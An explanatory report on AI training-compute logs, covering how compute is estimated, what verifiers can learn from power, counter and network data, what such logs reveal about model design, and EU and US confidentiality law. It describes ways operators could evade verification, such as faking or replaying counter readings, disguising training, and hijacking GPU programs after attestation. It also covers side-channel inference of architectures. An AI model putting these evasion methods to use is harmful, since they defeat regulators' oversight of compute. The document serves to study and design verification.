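# Keeping AI compute logs confidential while reporting on them

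## What compute logs record and what a verifier needs to know

A workload log is a record over time of what a set of AI chips did. Data centers keep these logs for purposes such as billing customers and finding faulty hardware. The logs now matter for policy because some AI laws depend on how much computation was used to train a model, and the logs are the most direct evidence of that amount. But they can also reveal a model's design and its developer's plans. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another state) check a developer's claims about its chips without seeing everything the chips did.

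### How training uses chips

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, the model predicts each token in a text, meaning a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Each training step has three phases. The forward pass computes the predictions, the backward pass computes how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and the optimizer update changes the parameters accordingly. Running the model for users is called inference and requires only the forward pass.

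The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is two FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, as Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). That makes six in total, and gives the usual rule of thumb:

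training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule is rough but works well enough in practice. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, only the active ones count. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, from the trade outlet PPC Land, describes an example in which the European Commission calculates 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the same figure the rule gives.

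A much larger model, with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needs 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer might use 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so their average speed is below peak. If they average 40% of peak, a share known as utilization, the run takes about 33 days, or 12.5 million chip-hours. A single chip would need about 1,400 years. The 40% is a fair guess, since another of the Commission's examples in PPC Land, 370,000 hours on H100s for 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, implies a little under half of peak.

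### The thresholds, and who does the counting

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26. A US executive order used the same figure for federal reporting until it was rescinded in January 2025. The 33-day run would cross the EU threshold on its nineteenth day, while the same chips would have to run for about six months to reach California's.

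Under both laws, the developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the compute threshold. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and give its estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* let the developer choose whether to estimate from chip usage or from the model's architecture, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

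Whether compute counts toward the total also depends partly on its purpose. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, but excludes safety evaluations and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. No meter in a data center measures this total. Two batches of generated text can produce identical hardware readings even when the developer has to count only one of them because of what it later did with them.

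The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, accepts self-reporting as a starting point but says it does not replace outside checks. Logs are one source of evidence those checks could use.

### The layers of a log

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveys what cloud providers already collect about their customers' work, from billing data down to code. The table is also ordered from least to most detailed.

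| Layer | What the record holds | What a verifier could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity drawn by a building, a rack or a chip | Whether the chips were busy, and often whether they were training |
| Utilization counters | A chip's own readings of activity, memory use, temperature and clock speed | Much the same, with a better estimate of the operations performed |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing of data between chips and to the outside | Which chips worked together, and whether they were answering outside requests |
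| Scheduler records | Job names, start and end times, chips assigned | How the chip-hours divide among jobs |
| Code, data and saved weights | The program, the training text, copies of the parameters | What the developer trained, and how |

Power readings can reveal training because thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle in simulated readings for a whole facility. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, and other work with a similar cycle also triggers their detector. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took physical measurements by clamping a current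 probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, mostly because the optimizer update leaves a distinctive trace. Power is less useful for estimating the amount of computation, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

Utilization counters are built into the chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to code, data or weights. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised most effectively. The classifier also flagged about 3% of other work as training, which matters if every flag leads to a regulator's inquiry; Heim and colleagues thought an error rate of 5% might already be too high. A more basic weakness is that software under the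 operator's control reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. Reading nine counters once a second on each of 16,000 chips for 33 days would also produce about 400 billion numbers.

Network traffic logs also record connections between machines. In a large training run, the chips exchange data in patterns that depend on how the developer has split the model among them, while little data enters or leaves the cluster. A cluster that serves users has to receive requests and send replies all day.

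Scheduler records come from the software that assigns jobs to chips. They are the first layer that shows a run as a single unit with a start and an end. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills are a rough equivalent, and Heim and colleagues judge these highly difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. A developer that owns its data center writes the records itself.

The bottom layer contains the code, the training data and the saved weights, which are copies of all the model's parameters. Developers store these copies at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Each copy of the 200-billion-parameter model takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Only this layer would let anyone repeat part of the training and compare results. Cloud companies do not normally look at it, and their contracts generally forbid them from doing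 so without the customer's permission.

### What the verifier wants to find out

**Did a run cross a threshold?** Suppose the verifier knows only that the developer used 12.5 million chip-hours. At full speed those chips could have done 4.5 × 10^25 operations, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at double the 16-bit rate. Both totals are below 10^26, so chip-hours alone are enough to show that the developer stayed under California's threshold, as long as no other chips contributed to the model. To check the EU's threshold of 10^25, the verifier also needs utilization, because the 16-bit run exceeds that threshold only if the chips averaged more than 22% of peak. It also needs the scheduler records or something like them, since the same hours could have gone into two separate models of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each, both under the threshold.

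**Was the cluster training or serving users?** The experiments suggest that power, counters and traffic can distinguish the two well when nobody is hiding anything. But the distinction is becoming less useful. When a developer has a model write training data for its successor, the chips run forward passes, just as they would for a customer. If the data is not public, the Commission counts all of those passes as training compute, even if the developer generates 100 samples and keeps only ten. A classifier could therefore label every job correctly as inference and still miss compute that the law treats as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also expresses doubt that the boundary will remain reliable for governance at all, partly because the two kinds of work may come to look more alike on the hardware.

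**Did the developer declare everything?** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work. For data centers the verifier knows about, the main tool is compute accounting, which compares all declared work with what the chips could have done. This relies more on chip inventories, power and utilization than on code. A sensor can also detect departures from the declaration. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a model to the current that a chip draws during permitted work. The model detected all 188 staged episodes of hidden training mixed into declared inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine readings before acting on them. Logs from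 known chips can't reveal a data center that nobody has disclosed. To find one, states would depend on tracking chip sales, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

Most ways of protecting a log build on three pieces of existing technology.

A cryptographic hash is a short code, often 256 bits long, that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a log and later show that it has not altered the log.

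A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the keyholder signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash of the program it is running. Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel have trusted execution environments.

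### Why a signature at launch is not enough

A verifier would learn fairly little about a month-long job if each chip sent it a signed statement of the program the chip had loaded.

Attestation evidence describes a device at one moment. *RFC 9334*, a reference design for attestation from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes that a device's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence. The content may also be older than the signature. Verifiers usually send the device a random number to include in its reply, so that it cannot resend an old reply. This proves that the signature is new, but *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, a draft internet standard by Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), makes clear that it does not prove the device has measured its software again.

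Launching the right program also does not guarantee that it will behave correctly afterwards. *WarpGuard* (2026), a proposal for monitoring programs while they run, describes attacks that use a memory error to take over a program on a graphics chip. A check at loading time cannot detect these attacks. An attacker who controls the hand-over between the main processor and the graphics chip can also swap one legitimate program for another, or change its starting settings, without leaving a trace in the chip's attestation record.

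Even if the operator does none of this, the launch statement doesn't record how long the run lasts. On the 16,000 chips above, a run stays under 10^25 FLOP if it stops after 17 days but ends well over if it continues to day 33. The launch statement would be the same in both cases because the run starts with the same program on the same hardware.

The verifier therefore needs a record that covers the whole period and some assurance that the developer cannot leave entries out. Baker and colleagues outline a way to get this with secure boot, a feature that restricts a chip to approved system software. That software would issue a signed certificate for every job, and the developer could not delete a certificate or stop the chip from making one. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough to rely on against a determined state.

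## What the logs would give away, and to whom

Whether a log is confidential depends on which fact must be kept secret, from whom, and for how long. A developer might tell a regulator the total compute of a run, hide the model's size from competitors until launch, and never show anyone its training code. Baker and colleagues use the word "confidential" mainly for protecting models, data and code from theft. But a log that contains none of these can still let a reader infer a lot about them.

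### From compute to model size

Suppose the log of the 33-day run shows 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens read. The rule of thumb for training compute links these two figures to the number of parameters, so a reader can get the third by division:

parameters ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) = 200 billion

If the compute figure is off by up to 30%, the margin the European Commission allows, the parameter count lies between 140 and 260 billion. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the division gives the number of active parameters. The size of the saved weights then gives the total, even to someone who can't open the file. At two bytes per parameter, a 1.6-terabyte file holds 800 billion parameters, of which the model uses a quarter on each token.

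The compute total alone reveals less, since a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens would give the same total. But a competitor who guesses that the developer used between 20 and 120 tokens per parameter can still conclude that the model has between 160 and 390 billion parameters.

The time per training step also reveals the batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step. If each step takes about a second, the run has about 2.8 million steps, and each covers about 5.3 million tokens. Developers often choose the batch size after expensive trial runs, so a competitor who works it out from a power trace gets the result without running the trials.

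### What the messages between chips show

A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split the work, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers of the model and pass results along. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a study of network traffic in training, explains that the way the work is split determines what the chips send, how often, and to which other chips.

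Data-parallel copies of a model must combine their updates to every parameter, so the amount they exchange grows with the size of the model. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a proposal for reducing congestion in shared clusters, gives figures for two models on 128 chips. In the traffic that reached the data-center network, the data-parallel volume was 7.5 times the pipeline volume for Llama 3 70B and 29.4 times for GPT-3 175B. Someone who can see only total volumes on that network therefore sees mostly the part that grows with the parameter count.

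Pipeline messages are smaller but reveal more about the model's shape. They carry a list of numbers for each token, and the length of that list is the layer's width. If a message covers 8,192 tokens and takes up 268 megabytes at two bytes per number, the width is 16,384. A standard layer has roughly 12 × width² parameters, or 3.2 billion here, so a 200-billion-parameter model would have about 62 layers.

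*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) gives some reason to think such estimates would work. In its experiments, a 39-billion-parameter model was trained on 64 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, with the work split in two ways. The architecture and the split determined the traffic so closely that its volume could be calculated without running the model. A log reader would have to work backward from the traffic to the design, though, and more than one design may fit. For example, the 268-megabyte message could also come from a model twice as wide processing half as many tokens.

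The split itself is easier to recover. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that lets cloud operators diagnose a customer's slow training job without looking at the customer's code. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the tool correctly classified every communicating pair of chips as data-parallel or pipeline from one minute of network records. Without its noise filter, it misclassified some pairs, especially when the recording was short. It does not estimate the model's width or depth.

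### Small experiments and research plans

The large final training run may be the least informative part of a developer's log, because everyone expects a company like OpenAI to train a bigger model. Experiments used more of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute than final training runs did, according to an earlier estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

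*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their workloads, and illustrates the idea with invented rows. In one row, a named researcher uses 96,000 chip-hours to run a training script on a dataset called "web-mix-v9". Another shows internal use of "m6-preview", while the customers in the sample use "m5" and "m5-mini". A third row mentions "rl-envs-v2", presumably a second set of environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A competitor reading these rows would learn that the company has an unreleased model, that its staff already use it, and which researcher to try to hire.

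Replacing the names with random codes would help only partly. Developers usually test an idea on small models before training a large one. A log might show forty runs of similar length, then five that are ten times larger, then one that takes up a third of the cluster. A competitor could infer from this that the idea worked. If the series stops after the forty small runs, the idea probably failed, and a competitor that can tell from memory use or traffic what kind of idea it was can skip those runs. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of a research program someone could reconstruct this way, so the risk is inferred from how laboratories work.

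### What researchers have recovered from physical signals

Computer security researchers call an unintended signal, such as power draw, heat or timing, a side channel. Their experiments usually use much finer measurements than a log would contain, so the results indicate what the most detailed logs might give away.

The older work mostly concerns small networks on ordinary processors. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes several attacks that used only the power meter built into Intel processors. One of them, DeepTheft, recovered model architectures. Another recovered all the parameters of a network running inside Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, so isolating a program does not necessarily hide its power use. More recently, an attacker used rapid power readings from graphics chips, both on the premises and in the cloud,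 to identify a model's family and variant. Recognizing a known family is easier than describing a new design, and the new design is what a competitor would most want to know about. Telling training from other work, the task in the 2026 experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, is easier still.

Parameters are much harder to get from large models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that people have underestimated the difficulty of extracting weights through power analysis. Giving a regulator an ordinary log also does not give them the model, because the log is too small to contain the weights. One power reading per second from each of 16,000 chips comes to about 90 gigabytes over 33 days at two bytes per reading, while the weights of the 200-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes. Most of the readings also repeat the same cycle, so the log contains less information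 than its size suggests.

Outsiders can infer some design choices without access to the hardware. In September 2026 Epoch AI sent 262 prompts, between about 50,000 and 900,000 tokens long, to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models and timed how long each took to start answering. In the original design of language models, each token is compared with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The delays of GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol curved upward accordingly, while those of Claude Sonnet 5 rose in a nearly straight line. The results for Claude Opus 5 looked similar to Sonnet's but were too noisy to be conclusive. Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had made very different architectural choices, though the timings can't identify which alternative Anthropic uses. It also found that the squared term was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol, so outsiders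 may be able to notice a redesign between versions. The developer's own timestamps would give a cleaner curve because they don't include internet delays.

### Who might read them

Agency staff need a total and some assurance that it is right. The full log would also give them the names of experiments, which they don't need and could take with them to jobs in the industry they oversaw, as officials sometimes do. A competitor would normally see the log only after a leak, and would probably value the record of failed ideas more than the size of a model already on sale. The public may reasonably want to know whether a company has crossed a legal threshold. But anything published reaches competitors and foreign governments the same day, and they can subtract one published total from the next to see how much it changed.

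A rival state has more ways to break in. Heim and colleagues judge that cloud companies' usual security, combined with good practice by the customer, is probably enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. A rival state could also want information that a commercial competitor would not, such as where the chips are. If that state is itself the verifier, the other side may weaken its own security by being open enough to reassure it.

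The cloud provider already has much of the log. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also owns DeepMind, which competes with both. SpaceX has its own AI laboratory and rents chips to Anthropic and Google. The people who run the machines may therefore work for the same company as the people these customers most want to keep out, with only contracts and internal rules between them. Heim and colleagues say that cloud providers already share some customer records with outsiders, including marketing vendors and companies that help prevent fraud.

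The logs also contain information about a developer's customers. Dean and Larsen's sample rows include account identifiers and the number of tokens each customer used. Even without any prompt text, a sudden rise in one law firm's requests could suggest that it is working on a large case. Heim and colleagues warn that collecting some kinds of metadata could expose details of customers' data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering the prompts and answers themselves from physical signals, though on small devices outside data centers, where an attacker can get close to one chip serving one person. Customers could also use the logs against the developer. The number of active parameters largely determines what a model costs to run, so a large customer who learned this number from the logs could use it to bargain over the price.

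Some of these secrets stay sensitive longer than others. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. At that pace, knowing the size of a two-year-old model would help a competitor little, unless the model's successors still use the same design. A customer's medical question, however, may need protecting for a lifetime.

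### Testing the case for secrecy

The argument for keeping logs from a verifier depends on four claims: the logs contain facts outsiders don't already have, those facts would help a competitor or a rival state, giving them to a verifier makes a leak more likely, and the verifier could not do its job with less information.

A log showing the size of a developer's chip fleet would hardly reveal a closely kept secret, because much about developers' total computing power is already public. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of five companies from power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of data centers. It puts Anthropic at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million, and OpenAI at 1.74 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026),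 Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a single training run from the size of a company's fleet. At 40% utilization, 1.19 million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two and a half days, but the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

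Vladimir Nesov, one of the people who made such estimates, responded within a day. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. He now suggested 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. By the rule of thumb, these figures give about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier estimate. A single ceiling covering "most" of a year's models had led a well-informed outsider to revise his estimates of both the model's size and the amount of training data. The new figures are still guesses, and Kaplan's statement rests on records that only Anthropic holds. A log would have replaced the guesses with facts, so the claim that logs contain new information is true for single runs.

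How much a competitor could do with the information depends on the layer. A competitor who learned that a model has 450 billion active parameters would still not know how to train a good one. Records of experiments would be more useful for that. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic is an interested party, but its decision shows where a developer draws the line when an outsider has already seen the material. It let METR publish the conclusions but not the details of how its research worked.

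Some of this secrecy probably protects profits more than security. A model's running cost matters to customers and competitors, but it is hard to see how a terrorist would use it. Developers have also disclosed closely guarded information when doing so served their interests. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, laboratories had long regarded their loss curves as among their most sensitive information. OpenAI published its curve on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4, with figures for three unreleased models. Both companies were trying to influence how the industry might limit its own pace. Anthropic had also been calling since June for the compute threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, and the news that strong models fall below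 10^26 FLOP supports that position.

The reply is that nobody can publish a fact to customers and regulators while hiding it from a foreign laboratory. Commercial secrets can also matter for security if the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, since helping competitors catch up adds to the pressure to move fast. Even disclosing Kaplan's ceiling carries a risk. Commenters in the LessWrong thread pointed out that if frontier models need less compute than people had assumed, a hidden project would be easier to run, and a state considering one has now learned this from a leading developer. Loss curves are also an easy case, because they show how good a model is without showing how to make it. The commercial explanation seems convincing for the size and total compute of models already on sale, but much weaker for code, weights and records of current experiments.

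The claim about leaks is harder to assess. The developer and its cloud provider already keep most of these records, so an agency's copy would give a thief a third place to look. The added risk depends on how much of the log the agency holds and how well it protects its copy. Baker and colleagues accept that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, and partly for that reason they want verification limited to large-scale computing.

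The claim that a verifier could not manage with less information looks doubtful for a compute threshold. The regulator needs to know whether the compute used is above or below the threshold, and has to be able to trust the answer. Dataset names, layer widths and abandoned experiments may be part of the evidence for that answer, but the regulator doesn't have to read them.

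## What the law protects once a government holds the data

The simplest way to keep a developer's data confidential is to let the regulator read it and make it illegal for officials to pass it on. This needs no cryptography or special chips, and it takes developers little work. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in 2024, it estimated that compliance would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. But the regulator can still read the data, so the developer has to trust the agency's staff and its computer security. A confidentiality clause also doesn't show that the developer's figures are true, so the regulator has to trust the developer to some extent, backed by fines for false statements and its powers to investigate further.

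### What the European Commission can ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, except some who release their models openly. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, the documentation must include the training compute, training time, energy consumption, architecture, number of parameters and details of the training data. The developer must also explain its main design choices. Anyone who read the documentation for the 33-day run would see that the model has 200 billion parameters, without having to work that out from a log.

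The developer normally keeps the file until a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it. If the developer is based outside the EU, for example in the US, its representative in the EU must also keep a copy for ten years after the model's release, so the description of the model may be in two places before any official sees it.

A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to notify the Commission without waiting for a request. How much the developer reveals depends partly on how it estimates compute. If it calculates from hardware use, such as 16,000 chips running for 33 days at 40% utilization, it discloses the size of its cluster but not of its model. If it uses the rule of thumb, it has to give the number of parameters and tokens.

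The Commission can then demand any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could presumably include workload logs. If that is not enough, the AI Office can examine the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the office request access to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and whatever else the developer's own employees can use. A developer that refuses access or supplies false information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

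The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the examiners do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. If details of the model later leaked, the developer might have no record of who had looked at them. The technology trade association CCIA Europe objected to the draft rule in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), arguing that developers need such logs to meet their own cybersecurity duties. The final version kept the power but added the limit on when the Commission may use it.

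### Who may pass it on

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It did not change Article 78, but it gave the AI Office new powers over some AI products, such as on-site inspections and orders to preserve documents. The AI Office may use what it collects through these powers only to apply the AI Act. Article 78 does not explicitly set this limit for data in general.

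Authorities can share data with each other despite the confidentiality duty. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get information about the model inside it, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission and member states may also share confidential data with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must follow Article 78 and the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after they leave. Article 78 also exempts the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects press freedom and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

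A rival's advisers may see the data too. Suppose the Commission is preparing to fine developer B, and its file contains a document from developer A. B itself gets at most a redacted version, but a limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file unredacted, on terms that the Commission sets. An adviser who takes a job with B or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must report it and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents, though they will still remember what they read. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers.

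The Commission can also disclose information that a developer regards as confidential if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The developer has one week to object. If the Commission decides to go ahead, it must give at least one more week's notice. CCIA Europe had called the deadline for objecting particularly short. The Commission kept it but extended the time for answering its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

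A developer that misleads the Commission risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, but the act sets no fine for an official who leaks the developer's data. The official would face disciplinary action under the EU's staff rules and possibly prosecution under national law. The developer could also sue the EU for damages. If an outside expert fails to protect the data, the Commission can end the appointment.

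The public gets a list of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the act's term for models above the compute threshold and others that the Commission considers equally capable. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to more information, including its architecture and number of parameters, subject to the developer's right to protect its trade secrets.

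### Federal law in the United States

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information unless another law authorizes it. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses their job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under this act, though they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their data.

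The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from someone outside the government. For decades, when a company had to submit information, courts generally treated it as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

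The Supreme Court rejected the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received through the food stamp program. The Court ruled that the figures were confidential because the stores customarily and actually kept them private and the government had assured the stores of privacy. It left open whether information can qualify without such an assurance. When exemption 4 applies, the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids the agency to release the information voluntarily.

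The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense, has its own confidentiality clause. The Commerce Department relied on the act for the reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Any company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify the department by email each quarter, as would any company acquiring a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The department would then have sent questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and safety test results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

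Under the clause, nobody may publish or disclose the answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Commerce's regulations delegate that decision to one of its under secretaries. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine or up to a year in prison. The proposal would have kept individual companies' answers from the public, but it did not list which other government agencies could see them. Commerce often runs such surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA.

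The rule never took effect. The comment period closed in October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order in January 2025. It does not appear to have issued one since. But Commerce had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so it may still hold their answers.

### Redaction under state law

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detailed records with the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, they must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Every three months, or on another agreed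 schedule, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

None of these documents has to include a compute total. But SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a company that publishes a framework because the law requires it is in effect confirming that it is one of them.

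Developers also have to report serious safety incidents to the state. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law. But the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Whichever office shares a report is supposed to consider the risk to trade secrets first.

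New York's RAISE Act initially gave state officials more access. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their safety documentation for five years and make unredacted copies available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The public would have seen redacted versions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

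Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the safety reports instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules under the amended act as broad, and those rules may determine who else can see the reports. In both states the fines apply to developers, while an official who leaked a report would face the general rules for public employees.

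### A journalist requests the report

Suppose the developer of the 33-day run notifies the Commission that the run used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks allowed for notification start when the run crosses the EU threshold, or earlier if the developer knows before then that it will cross. A developer that planned the run knew the total in advance, so its two weeks started before the crossing. If they had started at the crossing, the deadline would fall at about the end of the run.

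A journalist in Brussels then requests the notification under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission consults the developer, which objects. Officials must refuse to release anything that would undermine the developer's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The journalist would probably receive a heavily redacted letter or nothing. Seeing the model's name on the Commission's public list, the journalist could conclude that the model probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, but could not tell how much more.

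In the United States, the same run would have been too small to report even if Commerce had finalized its rule. The cluster would also have been too small, since 16,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. With ten times as many chips for the same 33 days, the developer would have exceeded both limits and filed a notice.

A FOIA request for that notice would probably fail. Commerce would ask the developer for its objections, and the developer would show that it keeps the figures private. The rule itself would have assured the developer of privacy. Commerce could also cite exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret. Before 2019, the journalist could have argued that releasing a year-old compute total would no longer harm anyone. That argument is now much weaker, although a 2016 amendment to FOIA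 still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record. Courts disagree about how that requirement applies to exemption 4.

The journalist would have the best chance of getting a figure that the developer had already made public. If its chief executive had mentioned the total in an interview, the company could hardly claim to keep it private. A refusal might also reveal something, because only companies that had or planned very large runs or clusters would have had to file these notices. If Commerce said it was withholding a notice, it would confirm that the company was in that group. To avoid this, Commerce could refuse to confirm or deny that it had a notice, as intelligence agencies sometimes do.

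### When the data gets out anyway

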